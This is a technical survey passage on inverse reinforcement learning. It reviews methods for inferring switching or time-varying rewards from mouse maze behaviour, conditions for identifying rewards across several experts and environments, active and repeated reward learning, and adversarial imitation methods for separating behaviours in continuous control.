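Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, had assumed that motives change gradually, as thirst and fatigue do. Their reward is a weighted sum of K maps, each giving one value per place:

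rₜ(s) = Σₖ wₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

The maps uₖ stay fixed over time, while each weight changes by a small random amount at each time step, wₖ,ₜ = wₖ,ₜ₋₁ + ε, where ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ. For 127 places, 20 time steps and two maps, the model has 294 numbers to fit, compared with 2,540 if every place had its own reward at every step. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights.

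Ashwood and colleagues used recordings by Rosenberg and colleagues of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Two groups of ten mice moved freely for seven hours. One group was short of water and had a water port at the end of one branch. The other group was not thirsty and had no port. Ashwood and colleagues first selected similar trajectories, 200 from the thirsty group and 207 from the other. They chose two maps for each group. The thirsty mice had a "water" map and a "home" map, and home became more rewarding than water after about six seconds. The other mice had a "home" map and an "explore" map, which made leaving home attractive. In both groups, the model predicted held-out trajectories much better than two IRL methods with a fixed reward.

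Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL to the same 200 and 207 trajectories and held out a fifth of each set. HIQL had the higher held-out likelihood in both groups. Models with two intentions scored best in both groups on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Zhu and colleagues named the intentions "thirsty" and "tired" for one group and "exploring" and "tired" for the other. They concluded that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve.

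HIQL's advantage over dynamic IRL may come from individual timing as much as from abruptness. Dynamic IRL gives every trajectory the same weights at a given time, while HIQL lets each mouse switch at its own moment. If 100 mice each switched abruptly from water to home, ten per second over ten seconds, the shared weights in dynamic IRL would have to follow the group average, which changes gradually. The "thirsty" probability that HIQL inferred also fell gradually when averaged over trajectories.

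HIQL's reward is also more flexible, with a separate value for each action in each place. In simulations, HIQL predicted better than dynamic IRL even with a single fixed reward. Zhu and colleagues picked the best of ten HIQL runs by their likelihood on the test set, which makes the held-out score somewhat optimistic. Ashwood and colleagues also used held-out trajectories to choose their settings.

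In that simulation, a walker switched abruptly between heading for a goal and giving up. With a well-chosen σ, dynamic IRL recovered goal-seeking with an error of 2.97, compared with 5.58 for HIQL, but it recovered giving up poorly. Smooth models are still used. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) applies one to mice in a maze and to freely moving mice. Its reward step is tractable only when states and actions are discrete, so the inferred rewards come from the discrete experiments.

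### What a Markov chain forgets

In HIQL's chain, the chance of switching intentions depends only on the current intention. If a mouse keeps seeking water with probability 0.9 per step, its chance of stopping is 10% at every step, however long it has been searching. The chain doesn't account for whether the mouse has just drunk, how far it has run or how many dead ends it has reached. It can capture how often mice switch from seeking water to going home, but not what causes the switch.

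*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of dependence in a method called SWIRL. The chance of a switch depends on the mouse's current location, as in the 2015 taxi model, and the reward and policy depend on the last L states. With L = 2, the reward for being at the water port can differ between a mouse that has just arrived and one that was already there. SWIRL fits the model using EM, with a forward-backward pass in the E-step and gradient steps on the rewards in the M-step.

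The labyrinth suits this model because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Ke and colleagues used only the thirsty mice, but kept long stretches of behaviour without selecting similar ones. They trained on 80% of the 238 trajectories, each 500 steps long. The version with both kinds of dependence predicted the held-out trajectories better than versions with only one or neither, which stood in for the 2015 method and HIQL.

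They reported three intentions: water, home and explore. Adding a fourth improved prediction slightly, but mostly split exploration into two similar maps. On a scale from 0 to 1, arriving at the port in the explore mode was worth 0.7, staying there 0.4 and leaving 1.0. This fits the 90-second rule, which the model did not include.

Predictions improved further with longer histories, up to four states, the longest that Ke and colleagues tried. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. With 127 places there are 16,129 possible pairs of successive places, although most of them cannot occur in a maze, and over two million triples. Fatigue or satiation may build up over hundreds of steps, far more than a list of recent states can cover.

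### A recurrent network in place of the chain

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker's *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM), from May 2026, replaces the chain with a small recurrent neural network. The network reads the demonstration one step at a time, updates an internal summary hₜ, and outputs a weight fₖ(hₜ) for each intention. The responsibility of intention k for step t is

wₜₖ = fₖ(hₜ) πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) / Σⱼ fⱼ(hₜ) πⱼ(aₜ|sₜ)

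No backward pass is necessary, because the weights depend on the recorded history and not on the previous hidden intention. The M-step maximises

Σₜ Σₖ wₜₖ log fₖ(hₜ) + Σₖ Σₜ wₜₖ log πₖ(aₜ|sₜ)

The first part contains only the network, and the second contains a separate sum for each reward. Sheng and colleagues proved that this split is exact, so they could reuse HIQL's closed-form reward step for each intention.

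PRISM's objective splits by intention, as HIQL's already did. PRISM adds a longer memory and an E-step whose computation grows with K instead of K². The saving is small with three intentions, and the E-step takes under 2% of each round on the labyrinth data. PRISM also loses some information because its recurrent network receives only the steps so far, whereas the forward-backward algorithm can be used to infer from a mouse's later arrival at the port that it was already seeking water.

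Sheng and colleagues tested the memory on a simulated walker with a hidden frustration counter. Each barrier raised the counter c by one, and the walker switched with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9, between pursuing its goal and giving up. PRISM's error was 2.40 on the goal and 5.60 on giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for HIQL. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. A single reward fitted to all the steps had the lowest error on the goal, 2.06, but an error of 6.74 on giving up.

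PRISM used the same 238 labyrinth trajectories as SWIRL, and also three intentions. Its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these scores are averages per step, PRISM typically assigned a probability of 0.52 to the mouse's actual move, and SWIRL 0.48. PRISM found water, home and explore intentions much like SWIRL's.

PRISM's and SWIRL's scores may not be comparable, because the input to PRISM's network at each step includes the action being scored. Suppose a left turn has probability 0.9 under one intention and a right turn has probability 0.9 under the other. Because the network receives the actual turn as input, it can put all its weight on the matching intention and score 0.9 either way. These two probabilities add up to 1.8, so they could not both come from a prediction made before the turn. SWIRL's held-out likelihood weights the intentions using only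 earlier steps.

This could also help explain why PRISM's score kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added intentions, from −0.87 with one to −0.52 with six, since more intentions give the network more ways to match an action. In preliminary experiments, however, a variant whose switches depended on the previous observation scored about as well, so the current action may not account for the whole gain. That variant produced less interpretable rewards.

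Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of robot arms controlled remotely by people. They sorted the camera images into 2,048 types and treated each type as a state. The four intentions in their model corresponded roughly to approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. The likelihood was still rising at six intentions, but they chose four because adding more split the recordings into segments too short to name.

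### Goals, habits and dopamine

Better prediction is evidence that behaviour changes over time in ways that a single policy misses. It does not prove that the animal has the goals on the reward maps, because any policy π that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward, even if the policy describes a mouse that turns left purely out of habit. One such reward is r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The exponentials of these rewards add up to one in every state, so the future term in the soft-optimal Q-value is γ log 1, which is zero. Q then equals r, and the soft-optimal policy is π.

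HIQL and SWIRL allow a separate reward for each state and action, so they can fit habits as easily as goals. HIQL's reward step exactly reproduces the counted action frequencies, so counting actions for each hidden intention would predict just as well without a reward. Dynamic IRL is less flexible because each map has only one value per place. Its success against fixed rewards is therefore slightly better evidence that particular places attract the mice.

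A second experiment in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* shows how a change of strategy can look like a change of goal. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the spouts swapped once a mouse was choosing well. Each state was the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes. HIQL predicted the 64 sessions much better with several intentions than with one. The penalised criterion supported two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because that model was easier to interpret biologically.

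- In "exploitation", the mouse stayed after a reward and switched after a failure. It chose correctly 86% of the time.
- In "disengaged", it stayed after a reward but chose at random after a failure, and was correct 64% of the time.
- In "exploration", it switched whatever had happened, and was correct 56% of the time.

The mice may have wanted water throughout, and their attention or their beliefs about which spout was working may have changed instead. The model can represent such changes only as changes in reward.

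Ke and colleagues studied mice in an empty arena, where they had no obvious goal. Another program had already divided the video into short "syllables" such as sniffing, grooming and running. The researchers kept the nine most common and treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action. On 159 sequences of 300 syllables each, the held-out likelihood levelled off at five intentions. Adding history to the reward made prediction worse, perhaps because the researchers had merged repeated syllables, which left uneven gaps in time between steps.

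SWIRL also predicted these sequences better than standard hidden Markov models with no rewards, and Ke and colleagues took this as a sign that learning rewards helps. But they also showed that the two kinds of model are equivalent when each action fully determines the next state, as it does here. The difference in prediction therefore probably comes from the fitting, not from the mice having rewards.

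The arena recordings also included dopamine levels in part of the brain, which allow a check that does not rely on predicting behaviour. The correlations between dopamine and the five inferred rewards were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers a spread of possible rewards instead of a single value, reports a correlation of about 0.3 for the mean reward on the same dataset. These results partly support a link between the inferred rewards and motivation, but even a correlation of 0.48 leaves 77% of the variation unexplained. These methods also tend to give common transitions high rewards, so anything that rises with how often a mouse makes a transition would correlate with the inferred rewards.

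Changing the maze would be a more direct test. If someone closed the usual corridor to the port, a mouse that wanted water should look for another way there, while one that ran the route out of habit might not. An inferred reward could predict the new route before the mouse took it. The labyrinth comparisons scored every method in the same maze the training data came from.

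## One reward seen through several experts or environments (from 2016)

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments in which it observes a demonstrator. The reward stays the same, so the demonstrator's behaviour in each new environment can rule out rewards that fitted its earlier behaviour. For example, an experimenter could rebuild a mouse's maze to help infer the mouse's reward.

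Suppose an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at a nearby square y. The experimenter then adds walls that put x eleven steps away and leave y four steps away. If the agent goes to y and stays, y must be rewarding. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as x, because x is seven steps further away.

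For an agent that always acts optimally, no experiment can settle the scale of the reward or a constant added to every state, since neither affects behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh called this representational unidentifiability, and showed that an experimenter with full control over the dynamics can remove all the other ambiguity:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, in each one, between staying and moving to its partner. One experiment covers all the pairs and halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.
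2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying for good and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1−α.
3. Adjust each state's α by bisection until the agent is almost indifferent.

If the worst and best states are worth 0 and 1, and the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

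Most experimenters can change an environment only in limited ways, such as by moving a few walls in a maze. Amin and Singh proposed a greedy rule for this case, which chooses the environment that eliminates the largest volume of candidate rewards, assuming the least informative response. They proved that the rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested it on a 10×10 grid with a reward of 10 in one square, 1 in five others and 0 in the rest. With a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings left an error above 5 in at least one square.

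### Counting surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) lets tasks arrive in any order, even an adversarial one, because a household robot or a self-driving car cannot choose its tasks. The human has a fixed, unknown reward θ*, such as a preference for courteous driving, and each task adds a known reward R, such as a bonus for parking. The agent proposes a policy for θ* + R. If the policy's value is more than ε below that of the human's optimal policy, the human is surprised and demonstrates the optimal behaviour. The aim is to limit the total number of surprises.

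The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward it still considers possible, and acts as if the centre c were the true one. Let x list the share of time its policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted, and let x* do the same for the human's policy. After a surprise, two facts hold:

(θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the agent's policy was too poor

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the agent thought its policy was the best

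Subtracting the second from the first removes R and leaves (θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The true reward must therefore lie on one known side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, which reduces the volume by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d+1))). The cuts never remove rewards within ε/2 of the truth, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The number of surprises is at most

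2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε)

For ten unknown reward values and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065 mistakes, regardless of the number of tasks. Amin and colleagues also proved that some sequences of tasks force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε), so the two results differ by roughly a factor of d.

The guarantee covers the agent's behaviour, so the agent may never learn θ*. If the same task keeps repeating, the agent can copy the first demonstration each time without causing more surprises. The basic version assumes that the human reveals a complete policy. If the human shows only single trajectories, each must start from the state where the agent went wrong, since a fresh run might never reach that state. The agent then averages over batches of mistakes, and the bound grows by a factor of about 1/ε².

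### What a second expert adds

Economists have a related reason for wanting the actual reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model of people's current behaviour cannot predict the effects of a new economic policy, because people change their decision rules in response. They ask what an observer can learn about an agent's reward from knowing its soft-optimal policy exactly.

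A soft-optimal policy satisfies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the log of the sum of exp Q(s,a) over actions. Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any function, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward for which π is soft-optimal. Setting V to zero gives the reward log π that fitted the habitual mouse. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides only n(k−1) independent numbers. The n values left free are the shaping ambiguity.

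A second expert with the same reward, but different dynamics or a different discount factor, must satisfy the same formula with its own policy and its own V. Equating the two expressions for r(s,a) gives

V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)

There is one such linear equation for every state and action, with 2n unknowns. One degree of freedom always survives, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test. Write Pᵢₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a in environment i, and I for the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

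rank [ I − γ₁P₁ₐ , I − γ₂P₂ₐ ], stacked over all actions a, = 2n − 1

The rank counts how many of the equations are independent. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition that is harder to check. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the intuition that identification fails when shaping the reward with a different function in each environment can produce the same new reward in all of them.

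Unlike in Amin and Singh's experiments, two environments can be enough, and the scale of the reward can be determined. This is because the expert is modelled as soft-optimal with a known noise level, so how often it takes worse actions shows how strong its preferences are.

### Two rooms and two levers

A two-state example adapted from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows how the test can fail. A mouse lives in a box with a dark room, a lit room and two levers. In the first box, it is in the dark room at the next step with probability 0.75, whichever lever it presses and wherever it is now. In the second box, that probability is 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.9, the matrix is:

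| Room and lever | Dark, box 1 | Lit, box 1 | Dark, box 2 | Lit, box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, left | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 | −0.675 |
| Dark, right | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.775 | −0.675 |
| Lit, left | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |
| Lit, right | −0.675 | 0.775 | −0.225 | 0.325 |

Only two rows are distinct, so the rank is 2, but identification requires a rank of 3. Although the boxes have very different dynamics, the levers never affect where the mouse goes, so we cannot infer from its presses which room it prefers.

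Now change the second box so that pressing left in the dark room raises the chance of staying there by β. The last two entries of the first row become 0.775 − 0.9β and −0.675 + 0.9β. For any β above zero, that row is independent of the others and the rank is 3. In the dark room, the log-odds of pressing left are now higher in the second box than in the first by

0.9β (V₂(dark) − V₂(lit))

Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 in the lit room and 0 in the dark, and β is 0.5. In the dark room, the mouse presses left 50% of the time in the first box and 36% in the second. The log-odds differ by −0.56, so V₂(dark) − V₂(lit) is −0.56/0.45 = −1.24. Putting this into the formula for r gives a reward 1 higher in the lit room.

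### Limits to identification

Rolland and colleagues showed that changing only the discount factor can also be enough to identify the reward when the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead, as they did in a 100-cell gridworld. A single expert may suffice if it faces a fixed deadline, because its behaviour changes as time runs out while the reward stays the same. Cao and colleagues gave conditions for this, including a known reward at the deadline.

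Observing more experts cannot fully identify the reward when the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather or the stock market. If people can't influence the sunshine, their actions don't reveal how much they enjoy it. Rolland and colleagues proved that a reward for such a variable remains ambiguous even when the variable evolves differently across environments.

This kind of ambiguity may do no harm. A planner with the wrong reward for sunshine still acts correctly as long as it cannot control sunshine. Rolland and colleagues' second test therefore checks only whether an expert in the new environment would reveal anything that the earlier experts had not. In a gridworld with random wind, the researchers never identified the reward, but after four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added nothing and the reward they had inferred transferred to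 new patterns.

They found the same in a model of a firm that invests under random productivity. The matrix had rank 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward fully, yet the reward learned from two levels of randomness transferred to a third, much higher one. Restricting the reward to three known features, based on sales, capital and investment, made it fully identifiable, but this helps only if the true reward has that form.

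### When the dynamics are different enough

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer and doesn't measure how much data is needed. The lever example passes even when β is 0.01, where the mouse would press left in the dark room 49.8% of the time. If it instead preferred the dark room just as strongly, the figure would be 50.2%. After 1,000 presses, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, seven times the distance from either figure to 50%. Reducing the standard error to half that distance would take about 200,000 presses.

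A learner with less data could easily infer the reverse of the true reward, and both experts would look almost optimal under it. The mistake matters in a third box, where the mouse can choose to stay in the lit room or leave, and always returns from the dark room one step later. The mouse leaves 34% of the time under the true reward, but a learner using the reversed reward would predict 64%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced the rank test with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged form a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. With an expert in each of two environments, only the reward changes that lie in both subspaces remain undetermined. Constant rewards lie in both, so the first principal angle between the subspaces is always zero. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle between the remaining directions. The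 rank test fails if θ₂ is zero. It passes if θ₂ is small but positive, but two rewards can then be nearly indistinguishable in both environments and still be far apart.

One can picture each expert's data as a strip that contains the true reward, with a width set by sampling error. Two strips that cross at right angles overlap in a small square, while two that are nearly parallel share a long, thin region. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that if both experts lose at most ε̂ under the inferred reward, then planning with that reward in any environment loses at most

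ε̂ / (C sin²(θ₂/2))

where C depends on the problem. Halving a small angle makes this bound about four times as large. In a gridworld where one expert faced north wind and the other east wind, stronger wind increased the angle, and the inferred reward transferred better to south wind and to a grid with shifted controls.

The guarantee is too loose for deciding how much data to collect. For standard soft-optimal experts with a noise level of 1, 1/C contains a factor of exp(2R/(1−γ)), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million. The angle is more useful for comparing pairs of environments.

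For a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the reward transfers approximately to environments with similar enough dynamics. Transferring it further requires an assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix the average reward in each state under a reference policy, which selects one of the equivalent rewards. They then estimate the reward and the new environment's values together, so that small errors in the source equations largely cancel instead of directly affecting the plan. This makes better use of the data, but if the assumed averages are wrong, more data won't correct the resulting error.

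### Choosing where to ask

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, revisited Amin and Singh's question using noisy demonstrations instead of complete policies. The learner has a fixed list of possible dynamics, such as those of a robot arm carrying different loads. In each round it picks one and receives m demonstrations under it. The aim is to infer a linear reward that works well under all the listed dynamics.

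Their method measures information by how much the soft-optimal policy would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. The matrix H_P(θ) records this for dynamics P and reward weights θ. Directions that are pure shaping, or that concern unreachable states, get zero. Adding up the matrices for all the rounds so far gives Hₖ, the information collected after k rounds. The gain from asking under P is the largest eigenvalue of

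Hₖ^(−½) H_P(θ) Hₖ^(−½)

Suppose the learner has 100 units of information about one direction of the reward and 1 unit about another. Dynamics A would add 10 units about the first, and dynamics B would add 2 units about the second. The relative gains are 10/100 = 0.1 for A and 2/1 = 2 for B, so the learner chooses B for its next query.

The gain depends on the unknown θ, so the learner first cycles through the list until it has a reasonable estimate. It then always picks the dynamics with the largest estimated gain. After n rounds, the worst loss over the list is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

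d* d_U / (nm)

Here d_U is the number of reward directions that the list can reveal, and d* is a similar number that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. The result requires that the warm-up take at most half the rounds and that m not be too large. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. If dynamics outside the list depend on directions that nothing on the list reveals, they have a further error that more demonstrations cannot reduce.

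Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten sets of dynamics. Choosing among the ten made no difference when they were equivalent and mattered most when they varied unevenly. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics was 0.136 for the two-phase method, 0.196 for cycling through the list and 0.165 for an earlier method by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis. IRL from one fixed environment had a worst loss of 0.244, higher than the 0.200 for a policy that copied the expert's actions.

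Skipping the warm-up gave the lowest loss, 0.126, although the theorem does not cover that version. The theory therefore explains why choosing helps, but not how long to wait before starting. In a second test with 100 mazes, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When an expert wanders evenly through such a maze, it shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same, which a direct run to a goal would not show. The experts were simulated, and the learner was given their exact noise level.

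A teacher who already knows the reward faces the opposite problem of choosing examples that convey it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, first pick environments that rule out different sets of wrong rewards, then pick low-effort feedback within each. The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories, a correction or an emergency stop. If the teacher makes no errors, each type reduces to statements that one trajectory is at least as good as another.

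With five pieces of feedback in one environment, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, since each implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did better because they can also rank the alternatives against each other. Larian and colleagues showed that some ambiguity remains even then, unless the teacher changes the environment. With the same amount of feedback, their method gave lower losses in new environments than spreading the teaching evenly.

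### Experts who share a reward but differ in skill

Under the soft-optimal model, adding an expert with a different, known noise level does not remove the shaping ambiguity if the dynamics and discount factor are the same, because both experts leave exactly the same reward changes undetermined. Imperfect experts can help when the learner makes no assumption about how they choose actions and knows only an upper bound on how suboptimal they are.

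Suppose one driver always takes the left road and another always takes the right, and each loses at most one minute compared with the best route. The first driver's behaviour is consistent with the left road being three minutes faster than the right, but the second driver's is not. Together, their choices show that the two roads differ by at most a minute and that no third road is more than a minute faster than either, even if neither driver has found the best route.

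*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. Poiani and colleagues had already shown that imperfect experts narrow the set of possible rewards when an optimal expert is also among the demonstrators. The new method filters rewards much as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's near-optimality version does, but each demonstrator has its own declared limit on its loss, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit.

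These conditions are linear, so a standard solver can handle them. Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The set is guaranteed to shrink if the demonstrator spends a share α of its time on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before and its limit is below α divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if 20 pairs have been visited and the new demonstrator spends 40% of its time on others, a limit below 0.02 guarantees that the set shrinks, with rewards scaled to be non-negative and sum to one.

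Kim and colleagues proved two results about the rewards that remain. First, if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and their limits are small, that policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. The second result doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal, but for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit must rule it out. Under a correct reward, that demonstrator must lose almost as much as its limit allows, so that a move towards the wrong reward breaks the limit. A poor driver can therefore be more informative than a good one if the poor driver's loss is stated more accurately.

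They also constructed cases in which maximum entropy IRL has a fixed error even with a separate noise level for each demonstrator, while their own bound shrinks towards zero. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. Experiments with gridworlds and language model fine-tuning agreed with the theory.

The set still contains the constant reward, so the learner needs another rule for choosing a useful reward. The method also depends on the declared limits, which someone has to set by judging how much each demonstrator loses under a reward that nobody has yet specified. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes very little.

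## Separating behaviours in continuous control (from 2017)

A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, whereas a mouse maze may have 127 places. Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot common in this research, outputs 17 such numbers at each step. Dividing each into ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states, far too many for methods that plan again for every candidate reward. Ramponi and colleagues pointed out that most multi-intention methods needed either this repeated planning or a model of the environment.

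*CoMI-IRL* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) estimates that one pass of a nonparametric Bayesian sampler over 30,000 recorded steps would take about 50 hours with a neural reward and a planner. A version that replaced the planner with simple controllers, each steering towards a subgoal, ran quickly but sorted demonstrations no better than chance in four of five robot tasks. The sampler labels individual steps, so the test is weaker evidence about methods such as Choi and Kim's, which label whole demonstrations.

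### A code that behaviour reveals

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids planning. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from a policy's, while the policy learns by trial and error in a simulator to produce pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's.

GAIL assumes a single demonstrator. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, gave the policy an extra input, a code c with a fixed number of possible values. The program draws a code at the start of each run and keeps it until the end. A policy could still ignore the code and match the mixture of demonstrations as a whole, so a second network, Q, tries to guess the code from the policy's behaviour, and the policy gains when the guess is good. The objective is

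min over π and Q, max over D: E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_demo[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁L(π,Q) − λ₂H(π)

L(π,Q) = E[log Q(c|s,a)] + H(c)

Here D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the policy, H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and H(c) is the entropy of the code. When Q takes a whole trajectory as input, L is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour. Li and colleagues use an approximation in which Q takes one pair at a time, which saves computation. With two equally likely codes, L is 0 if Q always gives each code a probability of 0.5, 0.59 if it always gives the right code a probability of 0.9, and at most 0.69.

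Li and colleagues tested the method on a driving simulator, with camera images as input and 80 human demonstrations of overtaking on the left or right. Trained without labels, Q assigned 81.9% of the demonstrated state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for k-means and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. Plain GAIL overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. They attributed this to the discriminator, which scores each pair separately and so cannot detect that no human drove the whole manoeuvre that way.

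*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) also fed an intention variable to the policy. Later methods replaced the fixed list of codes with a continuous latent context.

### A policy without a usable reward

InfoGAIL returns a policy for each code, not a reward. As with EM-GAIL, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere once imitation is perfect, so *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) judged the discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

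Adversarial IRL (AIRL), the method of the 2017 paper, builds a reward into the discriminator:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s))

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D is now the probability that the state-action pair came from the demonstrator. Training still ends with D at one half, but this requires f to equal log π(a|s), which still distinguishes good actions from bad. The function h is meant to absorb shaping so that g can represent the reward. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AIRL identifies the reward up to a constant if the true reward and g both depend only on the state.

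### A few labels for unbalanced data

InfoGAIL draws its codes with equal probability, which makes it hard to give a rare behaviour its own code. Suppose 95% of the demonstrations show walking and 5% show jumping. A policy that walked under one code and jumped under the other would jump half the time, so the discriminator could easily distinguish it from the demonstrations. A policy that walked in a slightly different way under each code would be harder to distinguish.

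*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) lets the policy learn how often to use each code. It also trains Q to predict behaviour labels on the 0.5% to 2% of the data that is labelled, which ties each code to a named behaviour. On the unlabelled demonstrations, it trains Q to make confident predictions whose overall proportions match the learned code frequencies. A second, continuous input lets style vary within a behaviour.

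Averaged over five simulated tasks, the NMI between the codes and the behaviour they produced was 0.79, compared with 0.57 for InfoGAIL. Most of the gain seems to come from the labels. A variant with learned code frequencies but no labels also scored 0.57, while keeping the labels and removing the learned frequencies lowered NMI by only 0.04. NMI was 0.70 when the most common behaviour had 20 times as many samples as the rarest, and 0.63 in the hardest test of imbalance, where the ratio was up to 200. As Fu and colleagues acknowledged, someone still has to know the number of behaviours and label examples of each.

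### Clustering movements before learning rewards

CoMI-IRL needs neither labels nor the number of behaviours. It first groups demonstrations by how the robot moves, then infers a reward for each group. EM and the methods derived from it instead use the fitted rewards to group the demonstrations.

The encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It reads a demonstration as an alternating sequence of states and actions, and condenses it into a vector z of 32 numbers, scaled to length one. To train it without labels, Mone and colleagues pass each demonstration through twice while randomly switching off parts of the network. The two passes give slightly different vectors, z and z′, and the contrastive loss is

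−log [ exp(z·z′/ρ) / Σ exp(z·zₖ/ρ) ]

The sum covers z′ and the vectors of the other demonstrations in the batch, and ρ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. For example, ρ could be 0.1, with a similarity of 0.9 between the two versions and 63 other demonstrations. If the others each have similarity 0.1, the fraction in brackets is 0.98 and the loss is close to zero. If they each have similarity 0.8, the fraction is 0.04 and the loss is 3.2.

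This loss counts demonstrations of the same behaviour among "the others", so on its own it pushes them apart. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch one of six targets, the loss alone gave an NMI of only 0.44. Adding losses that pull the vectors of short segments towards each other and towards the vector of the demonstration they came from raised NMI to 0.82. These losses probably help because they favour features that persist throughout a movement, which demonstrations of the same behaviour are likely to share. Another term, which trains the summary to match its own local details, made little difference.

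Next comes a graph that links each demonstration to its most similar neighbours. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece is a cluster. Otherwise the Leiden algorithm looks for densely linked groups by maximising

Σ [ Aᵢⱼ − ω dᵢdⱼ/(2m) ], summed over pairs in the same cluster

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, dᵢ is the total weight of i's links and m is the total weight in the graph. A larger ω gives more clusters. The program tries many values of ω and many numbers of neighbours, and keeps the grouping that changes least, by ARI, when these settings change slightly. It also adjusts each link by up to 30%, depending on whether the robot's state responds to its actions in a similar way in the two demonstrations. This had little effect in Reacher.

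Finally, GAIL or AIRL runs separately on each cluster. With GAIL, the discriminator learned for each cluster may not be a usable reward.

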